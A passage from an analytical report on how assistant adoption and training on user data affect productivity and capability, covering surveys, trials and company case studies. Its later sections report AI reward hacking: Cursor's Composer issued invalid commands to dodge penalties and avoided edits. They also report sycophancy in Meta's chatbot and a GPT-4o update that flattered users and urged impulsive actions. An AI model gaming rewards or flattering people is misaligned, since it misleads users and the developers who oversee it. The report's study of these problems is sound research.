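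Cases in which a mass market helped are also weak evidence for the causal claim, because almost every modern project uses mass-produced parts, so such cases would be common even if the claim were false. Suppose 90 per cent of major technologies would show such help if the claim were true, and 70 per cent if it were false. One supporting case then multiplies the odds of the claim being true by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and four independent cases would multiply them by about 2.7. The true figure would be lower because the cases here are not independent: computers, graphics chips and web text are part of one line of development. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would give a modest result.

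Writers who expect slow diffusion, including Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, draw heavily on the history of electrification. The comparison is fair for delays caused by buildings, habits and regulation, but much less useful for the research loop. An electric motor could not redesign a factory or invent a better motor, so the history of electrification does not show how fast a technology would improve if it could do part of its own engineering.

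## How widely assistants are used, and their measured effect on output

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the sufficiency claim can now be tested against almost four years of evidence about assistants themselves instead of resting on analogies with electric motors. If the spread of assistants alone can transform society, people should already produce noticeably more with them than without them, even if whole economies take longer to respond. The first difficulty is that researchers disagree widely about how many people use assistants.

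### Counting firms, workers and hours

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. It originally asked about use "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Since November 2025, it has asked about use in any business function (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). According to TechInformed, the new wording almost doubled the reported share, so the old and new figures can't be read as one continuous trend.

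Just before the survey question changed, adoption seemed to have stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the old question that AI use, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11 per cent. (Weighting by employment counts a firm with 1,000 workers a thousand times as much as a firm with one.) *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used the new question from November 2025 to January 2026 and put the weighted share at 32 per cent. Firms cannot have changed that much in a few weeks, so most of the difference must come from the wording. Among firms that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer functions.

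In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the economists Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks according to a Labor Department database, and asked which of these they did and which they used AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Their summary, published by Equitable Growth under the same title (2026), covers nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

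The same team also asks people how much time they spend using AI. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the answers for the second quarter of 2026. All figures below are for the United States.

| Measure | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services, weighted by employment | Late 2025 | 11% | Mint |
| Firms using AI in any business function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
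| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | May 2026 | 45% | Equitable Growth |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | Second quarter of 2026 | 39% | The FRED Blog |
| Work hours in which people used it | Second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |

These figures are compatible. A firm counts as a user if one department uses AI, but not if its staff use chatbots on their own accounts without the manager knowing. A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as much as one who uses it all day. The share of hours is the most useful measure for effects on output, and it is by far the smallest of these figures.

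Gizmodo reports that OpenAI, using its own records of conversations, found that the work-related share of ChatGPT use fell from about 47 per cent in June 2024 to 27 per cent a year later. The number of work messages still rose over that year, because total use grew by much more than the 1.7-fold (47/27) needed to offset the smaller share. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline in this share up to December 2025. OpenAI warns that its data exclude company accounts and its coding agent, Codex, and so probably understate business use.

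The records also differ between companies because their customers differ. In the OpenAI study that Gizmodo describes, 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages were about programming. In a sample of a million Claude conversations from February 2026, coding was the largest use at 35 per cent, according to The Decoder. Coding's share in the Claude app also depends on how many programmers have moved to Claude Code, a separate product.

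Conversations are also hard to sort into tasks, because the sorting software has the text but usually not the person's occupation. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper both appear to be editing. OpenAI's classification puts more than 15 per cent of conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4 per cent of workers have an occupation that includes this task. When Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the correlation across tasks was below 0.4 for every pair of the four sources. This matters because several studies use such records to decide which occupations AI affects most.

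### Trials with and without an assistant

Researchers need a comparison group to estimate what people would have produced without AI, which surveys of use cannot show. The best-known early study, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The assistant, which used a version of GPT-3, read each text chat and suggested replies that the agent could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

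Customer support agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still did better than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions. The company did not assign the assistant at random, so this was not strictly a controlled trial. Support work also suits AI unusually well, because customers raise the same problems repeatedly and the company has records of how its best agents solved them.

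Experienced programmers had the opposite result with a much newer model. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR with 16 programmers, who worked on large public software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long they would take. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Tasks took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

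The researchers measured

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The programmers expected S to be −24 per cent, and after the trial they believed it had been −20 per cent. The measured value was +19 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from +2 to +39 per cent, so a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. The team also asked economists and machine-learning researchers for forecasts, and they expected AI to save nearly 40 per cent of the time.

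Becker and colleagues caution that the result applies to a particular setting. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the programmers already knew the code very well. A newcomer might have gained a lot from using an assistant. The comparison with customer support suggests that an assistant's effect depends on how much the user already knows as well as on how capable the model is.

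METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run programs by themselves. METR (2026) reported in February that S was −18 per cent for the returning programmers, with an interval from −38 to +9, and −4 per cent for the new ones, with an interval from −15 to +9. Both estimates suggest a saving, but both intervals include the possibility of a slowdown.

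METR considers even these results unreliable, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI, as the trial sometimes required. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and does nothing for the rest, and that all of them would take equally long without it. The true saving is 25 per cent, but if the programmer submits only the tasks that AI cannot help with, the trial will find no saving. Lower pay, of $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off. METR thinks that programmers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much faster.

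Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement, and participants in the first trial were wrong about even the direction of the effect. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same respondents estimated that the value of their work had increased by a smaller factor, between 1.4 and 2. METR's own staff, who knew that participants in the earlier trial had misjudged the effect, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

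Most other studies find gains. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives a typical range of 15 to 50 per cent, citing a literature review, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026). These gains are for single tasks, often ones that researchers chose because a chatbot could do them. If such tasks fill a tenth of a person's working week, even a 50 per cent gain on them adds only about 5 per cent to that person's output.

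### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to look for gains beyond single tasks, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. When programmers finish a set of changes, they submit a pull request, which asks colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that he wanted to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

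The company reached the target, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Because some of that rise might have happened anyway, he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and removed any change that all developers shared in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46 per cent increase. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, give average increases of roughly 14 and 18 per cent, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

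Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began to use AI, and the rest of the gain came with further use. This pattern would fit the sufficiency claim if the tool had stayed the same, but Anthropic released three new models during the period. The researchers tried to separate the effect of practice from that of better models by testing for a jump in output after each release. They found an equally large jump in August 2025, when no model came out, so this method cannot show whether practice or better models caused the later gains.

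The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not have to undo their changes more often. The pull requests also became larger, which suggests that people were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But none of this measures what the additional code was worth to customers. Over nine months, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

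Demirer and colleagues tracked work closer to the point where it reaches customers, using public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and Microsoft's usage records for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using such tools without the researchers knowing. The first generation of tools, which complete a line of code, raised the number of commits (the small saved sets of changes that make up a project) by about 40 per cent. The total gain rose to 140 per cent with the next generation, agents that work alongside the developer, and then to 180 per cent with agents that work alone.

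The gain shrank at each later stage. Developers with all three kinds of tool wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions that other people can install). The number of new apps also rose in three large app stores from mid-2025, most sharply in Apple's and Google Chrome's. Yet total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four marketplaces the economists studied.

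The explanation is that writing code is only one step, and extra code is worth little until somebody has decided what to build, checked it and persuaded people to use it. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, which means that more code is a very poor substitute for more checking. If the earlier stage accounts for a share s of costs, then under the standard production function making it free and unlimited multiplies output by at most

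(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

With s at one half and σ at 0.25, the limit is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Even infinite code would raise finished output by only about a quarter if people put the same effort into the later stage.

A firm can loosen this limit by moving people from writing to checking, or by letting AI do the checking. The company that He and colleagues studied let AI do much of it. Moving people is a form of reorganisation, which the sufficiency claim relies on. Letting AI check work safely probably requires more capable models, so any gain from it should be credited at least partly to capability. The estimates from Demirer and colleagues also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which they could not measure. Many developers had published no release before adopting AI, so the figure for releases comes from a much smaller group.

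### Effects on jobs and national output

Any productivity gains that programmers and support agents get from assistants have so far been hard to find in national statistics. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on American productivity has probably been small. They attribute most of the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI little or not at all.

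Early in 2026, some economists, including Brynjolfsson, argued that AI's effect on productivity was at last becoming visible. Fortune (2026) reports that he pointed to a revision that cut the estimated number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Because the economy had kept growing, output per worker must have risen more than people had thought. But Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in profit margins outside the largest technology companies.

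An article from *The Economist*, republished by Mint, gives reasons to side with Slok for now. Output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. Stricter immigration policy raised average output per worker by removing workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low. Spending on data centres also adds to GDP even if nobody does useful work with the chips. The article cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that estimates underlying productivity gains at close to zero after excluding the effect of such investment.

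Managers' answers agree with the statistics. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten saw no effect on productivity, according to IP Carrier's *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026). The executives themselves used AI for only about an hour and a half a week. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues got more positive answers from American executives, who reported gains mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. But the gains the economists could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived.

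Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could plausibly affect, such as accountants, teachers and journalists. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. By 2024, chatbots had not significantly affected earnings or recorded hours in any of these occupations, and the confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their working time. Small savings may not change anyone's pay even if they are real, and the study ended before agents became common.

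The main dispute about employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from a large American payroll company to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. They reported that employment in this group had fallen by 13 per cent relative to that of less exposed workers, even after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. One explanation is that AI does the routine work firms used to give beginners but lacks the unwritten knowledge that experienced staff have.

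Others doubt that AI is the main cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would also have hurt young programmers. Results also depend on which occupations count as exposed, and Bick and colleagues think measures of exposure based on chatbot conversations are probably inaccurate. Brookings calls the evidence on AI and jobs inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University, concludes that AI has probably had little effect on total employment but may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. A decline in employment among beginners in a few occupations would be serious for them but would fall far short of transforming the whole economy.

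### How much growth the time savings imply

The worker surveys can be used to estimate the total effect on output. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 per cent of American workers had used AI for work in the past week, and 6.3 per cent of all work hours involved it. If those users worked average hours, they used AI for about 16 per cent of their working time (6.3/39.2), or about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

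The researchers also asked users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) gives the answer as 2.17 per cent of all work hours. Each hour with AI therefore saved about 0.34 of an hour, or 21 minutes. Multiplying the three numbers gives

0.392 × 0.16 × 0.34 ≈ 0.02

Workers as a group would have needed about 2 per cent more time without AI. Vistage reports that the research team converted an earlier saving of 1.6 per cent of hours into a productivity gain of up to 1.3 per cent. At the same ratio, about 0.8, the saving in mid-2026 corresponds to a total productivity gain of up to 1.8 per cent since ChatGPT appeared. The saving grew from 1.81 to 2.17 per cent of hours in the year to mid-2026, which would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. *The Economist* made a similar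 calculation for an earlier period and got 0.25 to 0.5 points, which it considered almost certainly too generous.

Three tenths of a percentage point a year is valuable, but total factor productivity in the American private economy grew by about 2 per cent a year during electrification in the 1920s. Christiano's slow takeoff, in which world output doubles in four years, would require growth of about 19 per cent a year.

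The sufficiency claim is about today's assistants spreading much further, so it is fairer to ask how large the gain could become. Suppose people used AI in every working hour and saved 21 minutes in each, as they now do when they use it. They would save 34 per cent of their hours, and at the same ratio of 0.8, productivity would be about 28 per cent higher than without AI. Spread over ten years, that would add roughly 2.5 points to annual growth, slightly more than the growth rate in the electrification decade. An economy growing by 19 per cent a year would gain as much in about 17 months and then keep growing at that rate. On these numbers, today's assistants could in principle produce a change on the scale of electricity, but nothing close to Christiano's slow takeoff.

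Even the estimate of a gain on the scale of electricity is optimistic. People presumably began by using AI where it helps most, and a nurse or lorry driver would save much less than 21 minutes in an hour. No one in the survey of tasks used AI to drive lorries. The savings are also self-reported, and METR's first trial showed that users can believe they are saving time when they are losing it. Some of the time saved may go into longer breaks, or into correcting poor work that a colleague produced with AI.

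In other ways the calculation underestimates the effect on output, because it counts only the time people save on work they already do. It leaves out better work, new products and new ways of organising a firm.

### Whether the delay is normal

Economists who expect a large effect reply that earlier technologies also took a long time to show up in productivity statistics. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that people adopted generative AI at work about as fast as they had adopted the personal computer, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981, and American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. On that timetable, the gains from ChatGPT would appear in the second half of the 2030s. According to *The Economist*, much of the improvement in the 1990s came from retailers that had used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock.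 The J-curve may also be hiding some of the early gains. Carollo and colleagues found only small effects so far but expect large and lasting ones eventually.

There is some direct evidence that adaptation is under way. In a survey by Bick and colleagues, people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, and the researchers think learning from experience is an important reason. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code collections begun since 2022 but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, and the second figure could be due to chance. Similarly, electric motors helped most in factories designed around them. However, the newer code also used more modern programming languages, which may suit AI better.

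Other signs are weaker. In the third quarter of 2023, firms in the Census survey expected the share using AI to grow by a quarter within six months, but it grew by only 14 per cent. Their forecasts are now more accurate, but modest. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted in April that just over 20 per cent of firms expected to use AI in the first half of the year, and TechInformed reports that just over 21 per cent did so in the second quarter. Investors seem to expect more. According to a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026), financial markets react strongly to news about AI, while output and employment data show limited signs of broad transformation.

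The history of electricity supports the optimists most strongly on the size of the eventual gain, because manufacturers gained far more from rearranging their factories than from the coal that motors saved. Counting the minutes that an assistant saves could understate its eventual benefit in the same way. But the 20 or 30 per cent gain that manufacturers often reported happened once and took decades to arrive. It is also about as large as the 28 per cent gain that today's assistants would bring if everybody used them all day. For growth to stay faster year after year, firms would have to keep finding reorganisations of that size, or the assistants would have to keep getting better.

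## Training models on what their users do

Assistants can keep improving by learning from the people who use them. The growth models include such a loop, in which economic activity produces data and data raise capability, but they do not specify how strong it is. Several companies have now described how they train on what their users do, and have measured some of the gains.

### From a conversation to a new model

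Meta runs chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that play characters invented by users, mostly for entertainment and company. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how their team improved the model behind these characters. They started from Llama 3.1, a general language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had already trained, and produced 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. After the public launch, each round went roughly as follows:

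1. The product logs conversations, along with reactions such as a thumbs-up or a quick reply.
2. Filters remove conversations that fail privacy or safety checks and drop near-duplicates. No character may supply more than 3 per cent of the sample.
3. Trained annotators read sampled conversations, compare two possible next replies and choose the more engaging one.
4. A second language model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, so that it can score any reply.
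5. Candidate models write several replies to each real prompt, and the chatbot trains on the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning then raises its scores further.
6. In an A/B test, a random group of users gets the new model for a week while another random group keeps the old one. Each group usually makes up 10 per cent of traffic.
7. The team releases the new version, and conversations with it start the next round.

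The team needs a reward model because nobody can calculate how a small change in one parameter would affect how often people come back. A computer can calculate how it would affect a score. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y in conversation x, training the reward model lowers

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here y₁ is the reply the annotator preferred and y₂ is the other. Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to prefer either reply, and a two-point lead means an 88 per cent chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one.

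### What Meta's users contributed

Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement in these tests. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth, roughly how often people used the characters, and 19.4 per cent in depth, or how much people used them if they did so at all. But each test compared two whole versions, and some versions also had new features, such as pictures generated by the chatbot, so the gains can't all come from user data.

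To isolate part of the contribution, the team trained the same model twice, once on prompts from people talking to the latest version and once on prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts gave 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth. Recent use clearly helps, but records of old conversations lose value, so a developer can't build a lasting lead just by storing them. The reward models also became outdated. On live chats collected after their training, they predicted annotators' choices only 50 to 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

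Users' reactions were much less useful than their prompts. Thumbs-up ratings clustered at the end of conversations, where the chatbot often says things like "have a good night", so a model trained to predict them learned to favour flattery. People also rarely rewarded a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer. The team tried five kinds of signal and kept two, the chance that a user would continue and the chance of a thumbs-up. It used these only to help choose among candidate replies, not in reinforcement learning. So although the product had millions of users, annotators supplied most of the judgement about which replies were good.

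Live use did expose failures that the team could fix. For instance, the chatbot often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and training on examples from real traffic cut such mistakes from 75 to 1.5 per cent on a difficult test set.

There is little sign that the model became more capable in general. Nie and colleagues report that instruction following improved from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent, but the higher figure is for version 7, the last before the public launch. The Llama model they started from scored 87.5 per cent on the same test. Version 7 also scored lower than Llama on hard mathematics problems (50.5 against 68.0 per cent) and on a programming test (66.6 against 86.0 per cent). The public's feedback can't have caused these losses, since it came later. They probably result from the decision to train the model for engaging conversation rather than for solving problems.

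### Two loops at Cursor

The company behind the code editor Cursor runs much faster loops and relies more directly on users' behaviour. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which they can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. The team needed only one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

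In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and zero if it shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible edits elsewhere in the code.

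The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The product improved because programmers had far fewer bad suggestions to ignore. But the model seems mainly to have learned when not to make a suggestion, and the figures are little evidence that it could write code the old model couldn't.

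*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, its agent for whole coding tasks, in a cycle of about five hours. The team collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles produced them, so we can't tell how quickly the loop improves the agent.

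Composer also found two ways to get a better reward without doing better work. The team had been discarding any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, for instance when it tried to open a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. The team fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the agent was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

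Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people with work to finish will complain. Live use has this advantage only if people can tell when the work is bad.

Most of Composer's ability comes from earlier stages of training, and any later training on users' responses refines it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then pretrained it further, mostly on code, and applied reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions.

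### How many users a loop needs

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, comes close to a direct comparison of a model trained with and without user data. The model completes code as programmers type. When it made a poor suggestion and the programmer wrote something else, the system waited until the programmer had moved on, then recorded the code left in that spot. Another language model trimmed this code to what should have been suggested, and Tencent's model trained on the result. A correction like this carries more information than a thumbs-down because it includes the right answer.

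Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers at Tencent's cloud business accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Programmers outside the company later accepted 25.0 per cent of suggestions from the version without the corrections and 37.6 per cent from the version with them, so the model had not merely learned the habits of Tencent's own staff. This is good evidence that user data can improve a product substantially. But the model was small, with 6.7 billion parameters, and Tencent had already pretrained it further on 500 billion tokens of code. It also had one narrow task, and the increase doesn't show that it improved at anything else.

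The main experiments used only 50,000 corrections. More than 10,000 people used the tool each day and made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million requests a day. The training set therefore equalled less than 2 per cent of one day's requests. The team would have needed more requests than that to find enough good examples, since many produce nothing useful, but a large employer could have run the experiment on its own staff. In a separate test, results kept improving as the number of corrections rose from 30,000 to 200,000. More users may therefore help, although that test covered only one programming language and scored the model on how closely its output matched reference code.

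Airbnb used an even smaller group, 40 customer-support agents, in a pilot described in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The agents compared suggested replies while they answered real customers. They labelled more than 5,000 cases, and the company could retrain its models in weeks instead of three months. Training on the agents' labels raised the replies' helpfulness score from 0.658 to 0.713. Training on labels added afterwards, away from live work, raised it to 0.691, so about 60 per cent of the improvement (0.033 of 0.055) did not depend on collecting labels during live use. The effect on helpfulness was mixed for the largest model tested, which was already strong before the training.

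These cases suggest that learning from real use doesn't necessarily require mass use. A chatbot for the general public has a wider range of tasks and users, so it probably needs to learn from more people. But nobody has published a comparison of frontier systems trained with and without their customers' data.

### When people approve of worse answers

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model had learned too well what users liked, and OpenAI had to start withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, says the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

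Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users in A/B tests liked it, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that their approval persuaded the company to go ahead. An A/B test offers little protection if it measures the same short-term approval as the reward.

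Meta had a milder version of this problem. Its reward model rated version 12 above the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time on prompts from public users. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65 per cent of the time. Yet in the live test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The chatbot had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and the team afterwards treated any win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

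Flattery has causes other than user ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models with only pretraining already gave weight to a false claim in the prompt. They seldom abandoned an answer when the user objected, whereas every post-trained model did abandon answers. Post-training draws on paid annotators as well as the public, so these results can't show how much the public contributed.

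According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic if sycophantic replies are more common among its high-reward answers than among its answers in general. Suppose that a model wrongly agrees with the user in 20 per cent of its answers, but in 30 per cent of those that score highest. Training it towards the high-scoring answers will make it wrongly agree more often, even if most of the people who rated the answers preferred correct ones.

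Repeated learning from feedback can also reverse a model's progress. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave small language models 30 simulated tasks a day, such as buying a product that matched a request. Each night, the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. When the judge knew the true result, the model's test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two weeks.

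Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge each attempt from the user's reaction. In one experiment, this judge mistook polite thanks after a failure for approval, and three of the five models collapsed after their first night of training. With a more careful judge, four of the five stayed close to the best possible score for two weeks, but their scores fell over the next six. Clear approval was rare, so these models had few examples to learn from. This may explain the decline, but Kongsilp did not establish that it does.

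Reading people's reactions more accurately would not have been enough. In a simulated customer-service job, customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the agent for a cancellation or refund it had got wrong. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted for training were failures.

These were very small models with simulated users, and in the shopping tasks they learned little more than to complete a purchase. Larger models may be more robust. But users of any assistant can miss its mistakes. A programmer can test code by running it, while someone who asks for medical or legal advice may not discover a mistake for months, if ever, and may give the answer a thumbs-up in the meantime. User feedback is therefore weakest in some of the work that is also hardest for a computer to check.

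### Capability that needs no users

Developers can also improve a model without data from its users. Pretraining, which gives a model most of its general knowledge, can use text from the web, as it did for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Problems whose answers a computer can check provide a second source. Suppose a model tries a programming problem four times and one attempt passes the tests. The passing attempt scores one and the others zero, so the average is 0.25. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with this average, so the passing attempt is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. It then makes the steps in the passing attempt more likely. The model can repeat this on very many problems, limited mainly by computing power and the supply of suitable problems.

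Simulated environments extend the method to longer tasks. Cursor trained Composer 2 in a copy of the software that its agents use in practice, with files to edit and commands to run. During training, the model's average score rose, and so did its best score out of several attempts at the same problem. The rise in the best score suggests that the model learned to solve new problems and did not just become more consistent. Jackson and colleagues, who have good reason to promote learning from live use, write that simulated environments are the main way to train coding models and have "worked very well".

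Even so, knowing how people work affects what a developer trains for. Cursor chose a mix of problems that reflects the most common uses of its product. It tests its models on tasks from its own engineers' sessions. The median solution to these tasks changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. These tasks are a more realistic target, but they come from Cursor's staff, not its customers.

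People are the hardest part of the work to simulate. Jackson and colleagues point out that a programmer's computer is much easier to copy than the programmer, who may change their mind or leave out half of the instructions. Using a language model to play the user introduces its own errors. This is another reason data from real users may help most with work that is hard to check.

### Learning on the job

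Everything so far concerns developers who collect data, train a model and then release it. The case for public use would be much stronger if an assistant could learn a job as a new employee does and pass on what it learned to every other copy. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, argued in a 2025 essay that the lack of this ability is the main limit on the economic value of current models. A person becomes useful over months by picking up context and learning from mistakes, whereas a language model starts each session much as it started the last. Patel argued that if developers solved this, copies of one model could work in every occupation and combine what they had learned, which could lead to an intelligence explosion even if AI never automated AI research.

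An assistant that spent an hour a week with each of a million people would accumulate 52 million hours of experience a year. A full-time employee, working about 2,000 hours a year, would need 26,000 years to do the same. If some important difficulty comes up once in every million hours, a trial of 10,000 hours would have about a 1 per cent chance of encountering it, while the widely used assistant would encounter it about 52 times a year. For this kind of learning, a small group of paid testers couldn't match a large number of users.

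The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI trained on human writing will struggle to go beyond what people already know, and that future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods. But that experience need not involve users. One of their examples, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated some 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. Their argument therefore supports learning from mass use only for skills that an AI can't practise alone.

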